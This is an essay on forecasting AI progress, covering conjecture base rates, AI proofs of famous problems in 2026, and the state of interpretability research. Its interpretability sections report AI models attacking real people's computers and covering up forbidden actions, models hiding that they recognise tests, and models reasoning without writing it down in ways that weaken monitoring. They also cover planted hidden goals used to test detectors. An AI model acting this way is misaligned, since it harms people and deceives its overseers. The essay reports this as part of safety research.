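Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about the first two tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Todd gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

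Some forecasts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Other evaluations are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. They overestimated progress on one programming test and predicted only about half the revenue AI companies earned. But the group was unusual, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions 352 researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones to be "just right" overall. *2025 in AI predictions* found that published predictions about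 2025 were mostly too optimistic, but points out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Underestimation is therefore clearest in recent surveys and tournaments, where the organizers chose the questions.

In the early decades, by contrast, the best-known errors were too optimistic. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data put human-level AI sooner than the typical thirty years away, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. However, when the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys. The questionnaire apparently offered no option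 between twenty and fifty years, so the exact figure means little, but the early optimism may have come mostly from a few people who spoke in public.

Interest faded after the disappointments. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), of NISTEP, searched the Japanese expert surveys for topics that mention artificial intelligence. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in 2010, shortly before neural networks began their rapid advance. The latest survey has 44 such topics.

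People may have made both kinds of error because they judged progress by how well anyone understood the problem. The founders thought a precise description of intelligence was within reach. Recent forecasters knew that nobody had one, so they may have trusted the measured trends too little.

### Is a theory still missing?

Some critics think that machines trained this way lack something that only a theory could supply. Armstrong and Sotala cite the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in 2012 that nobody could build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the study of knowledge. Deutsch was mainly concerned with the ability to create new explanations.

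Erdil argues from the human brain that a theory of intelligence can't be strictly necessary, because evolution produced brains by trial and error without one. Searching without a theory could still take too much computation to be practical, so Erdil tries to estimate how much it would take. Physical limits suggest that evolution's search used fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations. By 2025 people had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI, and Erdil expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the number needed to find an algorithm as good as the brain's is equally likely to lie at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, a thousandfold increase covers three of those fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of success by 2030. Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a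 worse algorithm with more computing power. The 20% deserves little weight, because the even spread over powers of ten is as arbitrary as Laplace's starting assumption, but the argument that a search can succeed without a theory doesn't depend on it.

Whatever AI systems lack, they could find new mathematics by late 2026, which counts heavily against the broad form of the objection. They had solved a Millennium Prize problem and, by October, hundreds of other open problems. These later results are better evidence of originality than a high score on FrontierMath, which might have reflected skill without originality because its problems have known answers. Todd names Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, co-editor of *The Future of the Brain*, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

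A narrower objection, that models do worse when success is hard to define or check, is harder to dismiss. Developers can improve a model quickly when success is clearly defined, because they can reward it automatically for right answers, and a computer can check many proofs. Epoch AI notes that even tests of AI research skills use tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike most real research. The lack of a visible effect on the economy fits the idea that models are weaker at untidy work, but it also fits slow adoption by companies, and Todd's figures can't show which explanation is right. Since Deutsch was concerned with explanations, a fairer test would be whether an AI can produce a new scientific theory that specialists adopt. The 2012 objection, that such machines were impossible without a theory, is now more plausible as a claim that they learn inefficiently and do worse where nobody can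 check the answer automatically.

### One machine, two forecasts

The date when AI can do something and the date when someone explains how it does it can be far apart, as AlphaFold 2 showed for proteins. Forecasters can use measured trends to predict capabilities, and those who trusted recent trends did better than those who waited for a theory. A theory of intelligence has no comparable trend, so forecasters have little to use except a base rate. Davidson's formula gives about a 6% chance that such a theory will arrive in the next ten years, assuming a 1 in 100 chance in the first year and seventy years without one since 1956. More capable AI might help researchers find a theory sooner, but a falling training error isn't itself a step toward an explanation.

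Forecasting questions that mix capability with understanding are hard to resolve. The Japanese surveys of 1987 and 1992 included a topic on artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thinking process. An assessor looking only at what current models can do might well mark it as realized. Another might ask whether the models work the way a brain does. Answering that would first require an explanation of how both work.

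## Mathematical conjectures before and after AI proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case of what happens to a base rate when AI begins contributing to the work, as it did in 2026. A conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Anyone with the training can check a proposed proof line by line, and mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct. By then, researchers had already measured how long conjectures tend to stay open.

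### Hilbert's three problems

In a 1919 lecture on number theory, the German mathematician David Hilbert discussed three unproved statements, according to Wikipedia's *Hilbert's seventh problem*. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how often prime numbers occur. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The third was that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

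In his biographer Constance Reid's version of the story, Hilbert hoped to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved. He thought the youngest people in the audience might see a proof of Fermat's theorem, and that nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental. The problems were solved in the reverse order. Rodion Kuzmin proved the result for 2^√2 in 1930, and Alexander Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved the general theorem for numbers of that type in 1934 (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Hilbert problems*), nine years before Hilbert died. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's theorem in 1994, when a twenty-year-old from the audience would have been 95. The Riemann hypothesis remained open until November 2026.

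The story is weak evidence about forecasting. Wikipedia marks the remark about the third problem as needing a citation. Scientific American reports that Hilbert also allegedly said that if he woke from the dead after 1,000 years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A random ranking of three problems would also be exactly backwards one time in six.

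### A half-life of 117 years

Davidson's base rate for conjectures, about 1 in 170 a year, came from AI Impacts. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* explains how the group estimated the share still open at each age. The method, a Kaplan–Meier estimator, also uses unresolved conjectures. One posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 counts as thirty years without a resolution and then drops out of the calculation. This avoids a fault of Davidson's list of eleven technologies, which contained only successes.

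The results fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/117)

Here *S* is the share of conjectures still open *t* years after being posed. The yearly hazard rate is 1 − 2^(−1/117), or about 0.59%, regardless of a conjecture's age. This is surprising, because mathematicians should settle the easy conjectures first. Perhaps the number of mathematicians grew fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of those that remained.

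The sample has several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life too short. Some conjectures may become famous because they are very hard, which would make the half-life too long for conjectures in general. The far end of the curve is also based on few cases. The group left the last point, at 750 years, out of the fit because its value was zero, which the spreadsheet function could not handle.

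For the Riemann hypothesis, the fitted curve gives a 0.6% chance of resolution in 2026 and a 14% chance by the end of 2050. Davidson's formula, which lowers the chance after each failed year, gives about 0.3% for 2026. On the fitted curve, 37% of conjectures would still be open after 167 years, so the hypothesis's age is not a sign that it is unusually hard.

### The results of 2026

By April 2026, AI models had solved more than half of First Proof, a test of research problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) describes the reaction. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.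 The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. A forecaster needs the number of problems attempted as much as the number of successes. At AI Impacts' rate, mathematicians would resolve about 24 of 4,000 notable conjectures in a year, so resolving 372 would take them roughly sixteen years. This comparison overstates the model's performance, because some of the 372 results were only partial and most of the problems were probably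 less famous than those on Wikipedia.

Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. The refutation means that no such *c* exists. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, according to The New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic then posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input.

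Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, lie on a single line. This is equivalent to saying that a simple formula for the number of primes below *x* has the smallest error it could have.

A list of problems fixed in advance is a fairer test than spectacular results picked out afterwards. Six Millennium problems were open at the start of 2026, and AI solved two of them. If each problem had kept its old 0.59% chance of being solved that year, independent of the others, the probability that two or more would be solved was about 1 in 2,000, so the old rate had evidently stopped applying.

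### What forecasters expected

*Riemann Hypothesis*, a 2021 essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, used two methods to estimate when the hypothesis would be solved. The first assumed that effort on the problem had grown by 2% a year, so that all past effort equaled 50 years of work at the 2021 level. Under Laplace's rule, a solution has even odds of arriving by the time total effort doubles, which takes 35 years at that growth rate. The second method used the Millennium problems, of which mathematicians had solved one out of seven in 21 years. Laplace's rule then gives a (1 + 1)/(21 × 7 + 2), or 1.34%, chance of a solution each year.

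| Date of forecast | Source of forecast | Expected resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Growth of effort | 2056 |
| 2021 | Rate for Millennium problems | 2073 |
| 2021 | Metaculus users | 2067 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus users (21 people) | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus users | 2035 |

Tao's date comes from *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Metaculus users moved their forecasts earlier during 2026, but a few days before the announcement their forecast was still nine years too late. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many users don't keep their forecasts current, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

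Forecasters did better on whether AI would be involved. By November 2025, the forecast on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) was 38%. The outcome is still open to argument, because the Navier–Stokes announcement set off a debate about how much of the credit belonged to people.

Claude gave the lowest estimate. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within forty days, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Its answer was close to the 0.06% implied by AI Impacts' historical rate. The Metaculus date of 2035 implied about 0.8%, assuming a constant hazard rate. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's worst mistake was to overlook that the question itself was evidence, since people rarely ask about a proof in the next forty days unless something has happened.

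Even in mathematics, the date a forecast resolves depends on its wording. In early 2026, traders in a small prediction market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put a 75% chance on no proof. To count, a proof had to pass peer review and be published in a prestigious journal. Alpöge's proof would not have met this criterion in November, although computers had checked every step by then.

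### What the calendar left out

Few people had been working directly on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. The 167 years it had been open therefore included far fewer failed attempts than that length of time suggests, and an AI model can put a great deal of work into a problem in a few weeks.

On the essay's own figures, this could matter a lot. With past effort equal to fifty ordinary years, the next ordinary year had a chance of about 1/51, or 2%. Forecasting by the calendar gives this figure because it assumes that AI did not change the year's effort. If AI had multiplied that effort by ten, the chance would have been 10/60, or 17%. Multiplying it by a hundred would have given 100/150, or 67%. Nobody knows the true multiple, and Davidson rejects this version of the effort clock because it ignores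 diminishing returns.

In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The number theorist James Maynard told TechSpot that, even on a very optimistic view, such approaches offered "no pathway" to the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the solution was no closer than a week earlier.

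Maynard may well have been right about those approaches. The successful argument descends from a different one, which the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, less than six weeks later. If the experts made a mistake, it was treating the lack of a visible route as evidence about when a proof would come. This was reasonable when humans did the research, since they usually take years to develop a new approach.

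The resolutions of different conjectures also stopped being independent of each other. In the past, each conjecture mostly needed its own idea, so a forecaster could learn little about fluid flow problems from a proof of Fermat's theorem. In 2026, many could be resolved once a sufficiently capable model existed. Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other, after decades without a refutation. A forecaster who saw the Jacobian conjecture resolved in July should therefore have raised their estimate of the chance that each other famous problem would be resolved.

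Häggström discusses a different explanation, that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought. The AI researcher Nate Soares accepted this, but replied that finding much better AI algorithms might then also be easier than people think. Whether the problems were easy or the models were strong, the old half-life is too long for forecasting the conjectures that remain.

### Seventeen million lines

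Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. They checked this one in about a day, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

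- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written programs accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

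Few resolution criteria in science are this strict. But the proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

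The outline is less mysterious than the length suggests. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Long chains of constructions from number theory put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, across arbitrarily distant stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in those sums that the limit rules out, so no such zero exists.
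3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page reader's guide written with the help of three AI systems. As of November 22, it reduced the key inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms but did not prove any of them outright. Readers could follow why the inequality leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but they still had to rely on the computer's check for the inequality itself.

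Alpöge had predicted that others would massively simplify the argument, probably at once. On November 25 the GitHub user lsernau posted a version in *grh-lean* with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked that version too. It shows that most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary, and a specialist could in principle read it. But it would still fill about 1,500 pages at fifty lines to a page, and a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to understand.

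It is hard to forecast from past cases how long the rest will take. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ, is a discouraging precedent. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by having a computer check many cases, and for decades afterwards every known proof still needed a computer.

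Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting proofs. By digesting, he means explaining a result, checking it and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) calls the current emphasis on automated problem solving excessive and wants AI tools to support mathematical understanding. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess. Chess players can accept a winning move without an explanation, but many mathematicians want a proof mainly for the ideas it contains. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof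 of the Riemann hypothesis*).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably not an advance in understanding yet. Experts accept it, and its method has already produced a more general theorem, but Alpöge and Claude were the ones who applied the method to that theorem. Although the question of when somebody would prove the hypothesis was resolved in November 2026, a forecast of when number theorists would understand why it is true would still be open. No study has measured a half-life for the wait for understanding.

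### Two forecasts for P versus NP

The best-known open problem, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, written P ≠ NP. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT within such a limit would prove that P = NP. The new algorithms are faster than expected but still far too slow.

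Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog on November 25, 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, after just seeing a run of AI results in the field. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

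Fortnow's argument resembles what experts said about the Riemann hypothesis in August, and the next three months showed that the lack of a known approach is little help in predicting when a proof will come. But the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports Aaronson less than it may seem to, because it required a model to find methods that work, whereas proving P ≠ NP requires showing that no method works, including those nobody has thought of. Drexler drew the same contrast between designs and physical theories. However, the Riemann hypothesis is also a statement about infinitely many cases, so AI can evidently prove some claims of that type.

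Neither of them gave a probability, and a proof in 2040 could refute Fortnow while giving little support to Aaronson. Prediction markets are more specific but erratic. In late November, traders put the chance of someone resolving the question before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. A year before, the Metaculus forecast had been September 2072. The problem was still open on December 3, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding ‘VP versus VNP’ conjecture* (2026).

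### Do proofs predict progress elsewhere?

Forecasters disagree about whether the speed-up in mathematics will spread to work that is harder to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on those abilities. On this view, a year of famous proofs is a poor reference class for science in general, because a model can check its attempted proofs automatically, which isn't possible for most research questions.

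The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew the opposite conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

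Whether the chasm lasts depends largely on how checkable AI research is. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. If he is right, progress on checkable tasks could produce models that are also better at open-ended work, and the chasm would be temporary. But AI research also involves judgments that can't be tested, such as which results matter and whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

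The proofs offer some evidence for each side. Physics World argues that posing problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them, and AI's most famous results of 2026 answered questions people had posed. The August result is a partial exception, since Claude made progress on a problem other than the one it had been given. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland told TechSpot that this was evidence of AI doing interesting research beyond the problems people give it. On the other hand, Alpöge and Claude finished a proof, and every checker accepted it, before anyone had an account that mathematicians could read, which is what Kapoor and colleagues would expect.

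The Riemann proof could also provide a test of Patel's extrapolation. Number theorists now need a readable explanation of the key inequality, and no program can certify that an explanation is good. If, within a few months, AI systems write one that specialists can use to prove new results themselves, the extrapolation will look more reasonable. If people have to do most of that work over several years, forecasters should be cautious about applying the pace of 2026 to anything a computer can't check.

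## Interpretability of neural networks

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. Like number theorists with the Riemann proof, they can confirm that the machine got an answer right without knowing why its method works. But unlike most scientists, they can record every internal value of the system they study as it runs, change any of those values and run the network again, because a network is a set of numbers in a computer.

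### Neurons, features and circuits

An artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds the products and passes on a result called its activation. To interpret a neuron, researchers collect the inputs that activate it strongly. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei dates the field's early era to 2014–2020, when researchers found neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to cars or to wheels. They could even trace the car neuron's activation to wheel neurons that were active in the lower part of the picture.

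A circuit is a group of parts in a neural network that work together. For example, when someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing "Dallas" triggers activity representing "Texas", which combines with activity representing "capital" to trigger "Austin".

Many neurons, however, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for understanding a network. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers call a concept represented this way a feature.

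They look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first:

**a** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **a** is the list of activations at one point in the network, each **d** is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and only a few of the *f*s are above zero for any given input. If one pattern appears whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers can label it and then check the label by strengthening the pattern. When Anthropic did this, its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The company found more than 30 million of these patterns, called features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million is at most 3% of them.

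### Full accounts, detectors and partial readings

The field's most ambitious goal is a full account of a network's mechanisms. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which researchers compared producing one to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They hoped such an account would explain known safety problems and perhaps reveal those of future models in advance.

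A forecast that researchers will fully explain a neural network needs a rule for deciding when an explanation is good enough. A survey of the field announced by the University of Oxford in November 2026 proposes judging explanations in five areas: whether they identify the processes that cause a behavior, how completely they explain it, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Forecasters would still have to set a pass mark for each area and decide how to count an explanation that passes only four.

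Reliably detecting particular problems, such as a tendency to deceive, is closer to an engineering milestone. A detector can work without anyone knowing why, and researchers can test it by planting a problem in a model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) cites a study in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know the goal, practiced finding it.

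Other researchers want only partial readings to use alongside other evidence. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Rob Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with him, described the more modest aim of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. Taken literally, this would miss a given concept about one time in five, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81.

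Researchers can already partly read neural networks, so this no longer needs a forecast. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must carry. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training rewards only good reconstruction, a description can read well and still be wrong, so the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

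### The 2027 goal

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic, the company he heads, aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". The 2027 date is a goal and the 2030 to 2035 range is a forecast, a distinction that matters for scoring, as it did for the cancer institute's target dates. Like the institute, Amodei was also asking others to put more resources into the work.

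The goal's deadline has not passed, but Anthropic was not close to meeting it in early December 2026. Its researchers had built monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company was running them on models in use. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. METR, an outside evaluation group, had called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. A sudden improvement in 2027 is possible, particularly now that AI does some of the research, but a forecaster should probably put the chance of meeting the goal on time well below 50%.

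Even a large improvement might not settle whether Anthropic has met its goal. If a tool finds 16 of 20 planted problems (invented figures), we still can't calculate what share it detects of the problems that arise on their own in training, because nobody has a complete list of those. To make the goal resolvable, Anthropic would have to name a set of tests and a pass mark in advance.

### What 912 researchers expected of 2028

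The other dated forecast comes from a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The organizers asked 912 of them whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know a system's true reasons for a choice. Only 20% gave this better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of 10% to 40%.

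Later evidence favors the doubters. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2026 a user could read much of it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If this continues, written explanations will leave out more of what determines a system's choices. Tools that read activations could recover some of the missing information, but ordinary users would need access to them.

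Respondents to the same survey were far too pessimistic about AI's capabilities. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about three. That error is only weak evidence that they were also too pessimistic about explanations, because the methods that made models better at mathematics also helped them solve problems without writing out the steps.

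### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and his colleagues had found useful things inside models, including signs that a model plans ahead. But they wrote that these successes came from a highly incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

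The team's main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. The team and others had steadily improved how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a network's activations, but the remaining error was substantial and did not seem to be disappearing, and nobody knew how small it had to be. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge. They remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

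The team also gave two reasons the remaining work would be hard. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the disabled part normally does. Models had also begun to act over long sequences of steps, using software tools and reading the results. An explanation of how a model produces one word covers very little of that behavior.

Researchers at Anthropic changed a model's behavior without a full account of how it worked. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team compared its activations on two contrasting prompts, took the difference to represent awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behavior then appeared about 8% of the time. This simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders,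 which the field had worked on for years.

Nanda's team argued that researchers should measure progress by tasks with a clear result, and should usually try the simplest method first. It did not claim that full reverse-engineering was impossible. The team accepted that important discoveries might often come from open-ended curiosity, with no useful task attached at the start, and reported internal disagreement about this, but thought the field already had more than enough curiosity-driven work.

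### Anthropic follows a year later

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had long been the leading advocate of the ambitious program. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

Lindsey acknowledges that a full account has proved difficult, but most of the reasons given for Anthropic's change in priorities concern what interpretability research was needed for. Written reasoning was becoming a less dependable guide to what models were doing. Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". These are good reasons to change priorities even if a full account were only five years away,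 so Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's about whether a full account is feasible.

A forecaster should still count both decisions against an early full account. The people best placed to judge the work chose to do something else, which also reduces the effort going into it. Similarly, the dates in the 1976 fusion plan assumed spending that never came. The effort taken from full reverse-engineering goes to detection, so the same news could move forecasts for the two goals in opposite directions.

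### Are neurons readable after all?

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find the original evidence for superposition. In one famous circuit, an image network seemed to store the concept of a car among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later part of the network read this supposed car representation back out of the dog neurons.

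In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights are public, Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that seemed to have a mix of jobs had extended a single one. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

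Two earlier results were much worse. In 2023, Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 because they couldn't form a hypothesis about it, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Forecasters can't extrapolate from the rise from 1.7% to 90%, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata gave a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

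The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), gives more precise results for a related model in which each token passes through only a few blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, simulating it from its description repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing it.

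*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, 2026), written for an Anthropic fellowship program, supports part of this. It examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, since a neuron could contribute different concepts at different times.

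Neurons can be readable without being better tools than existing methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behavior in altered models.

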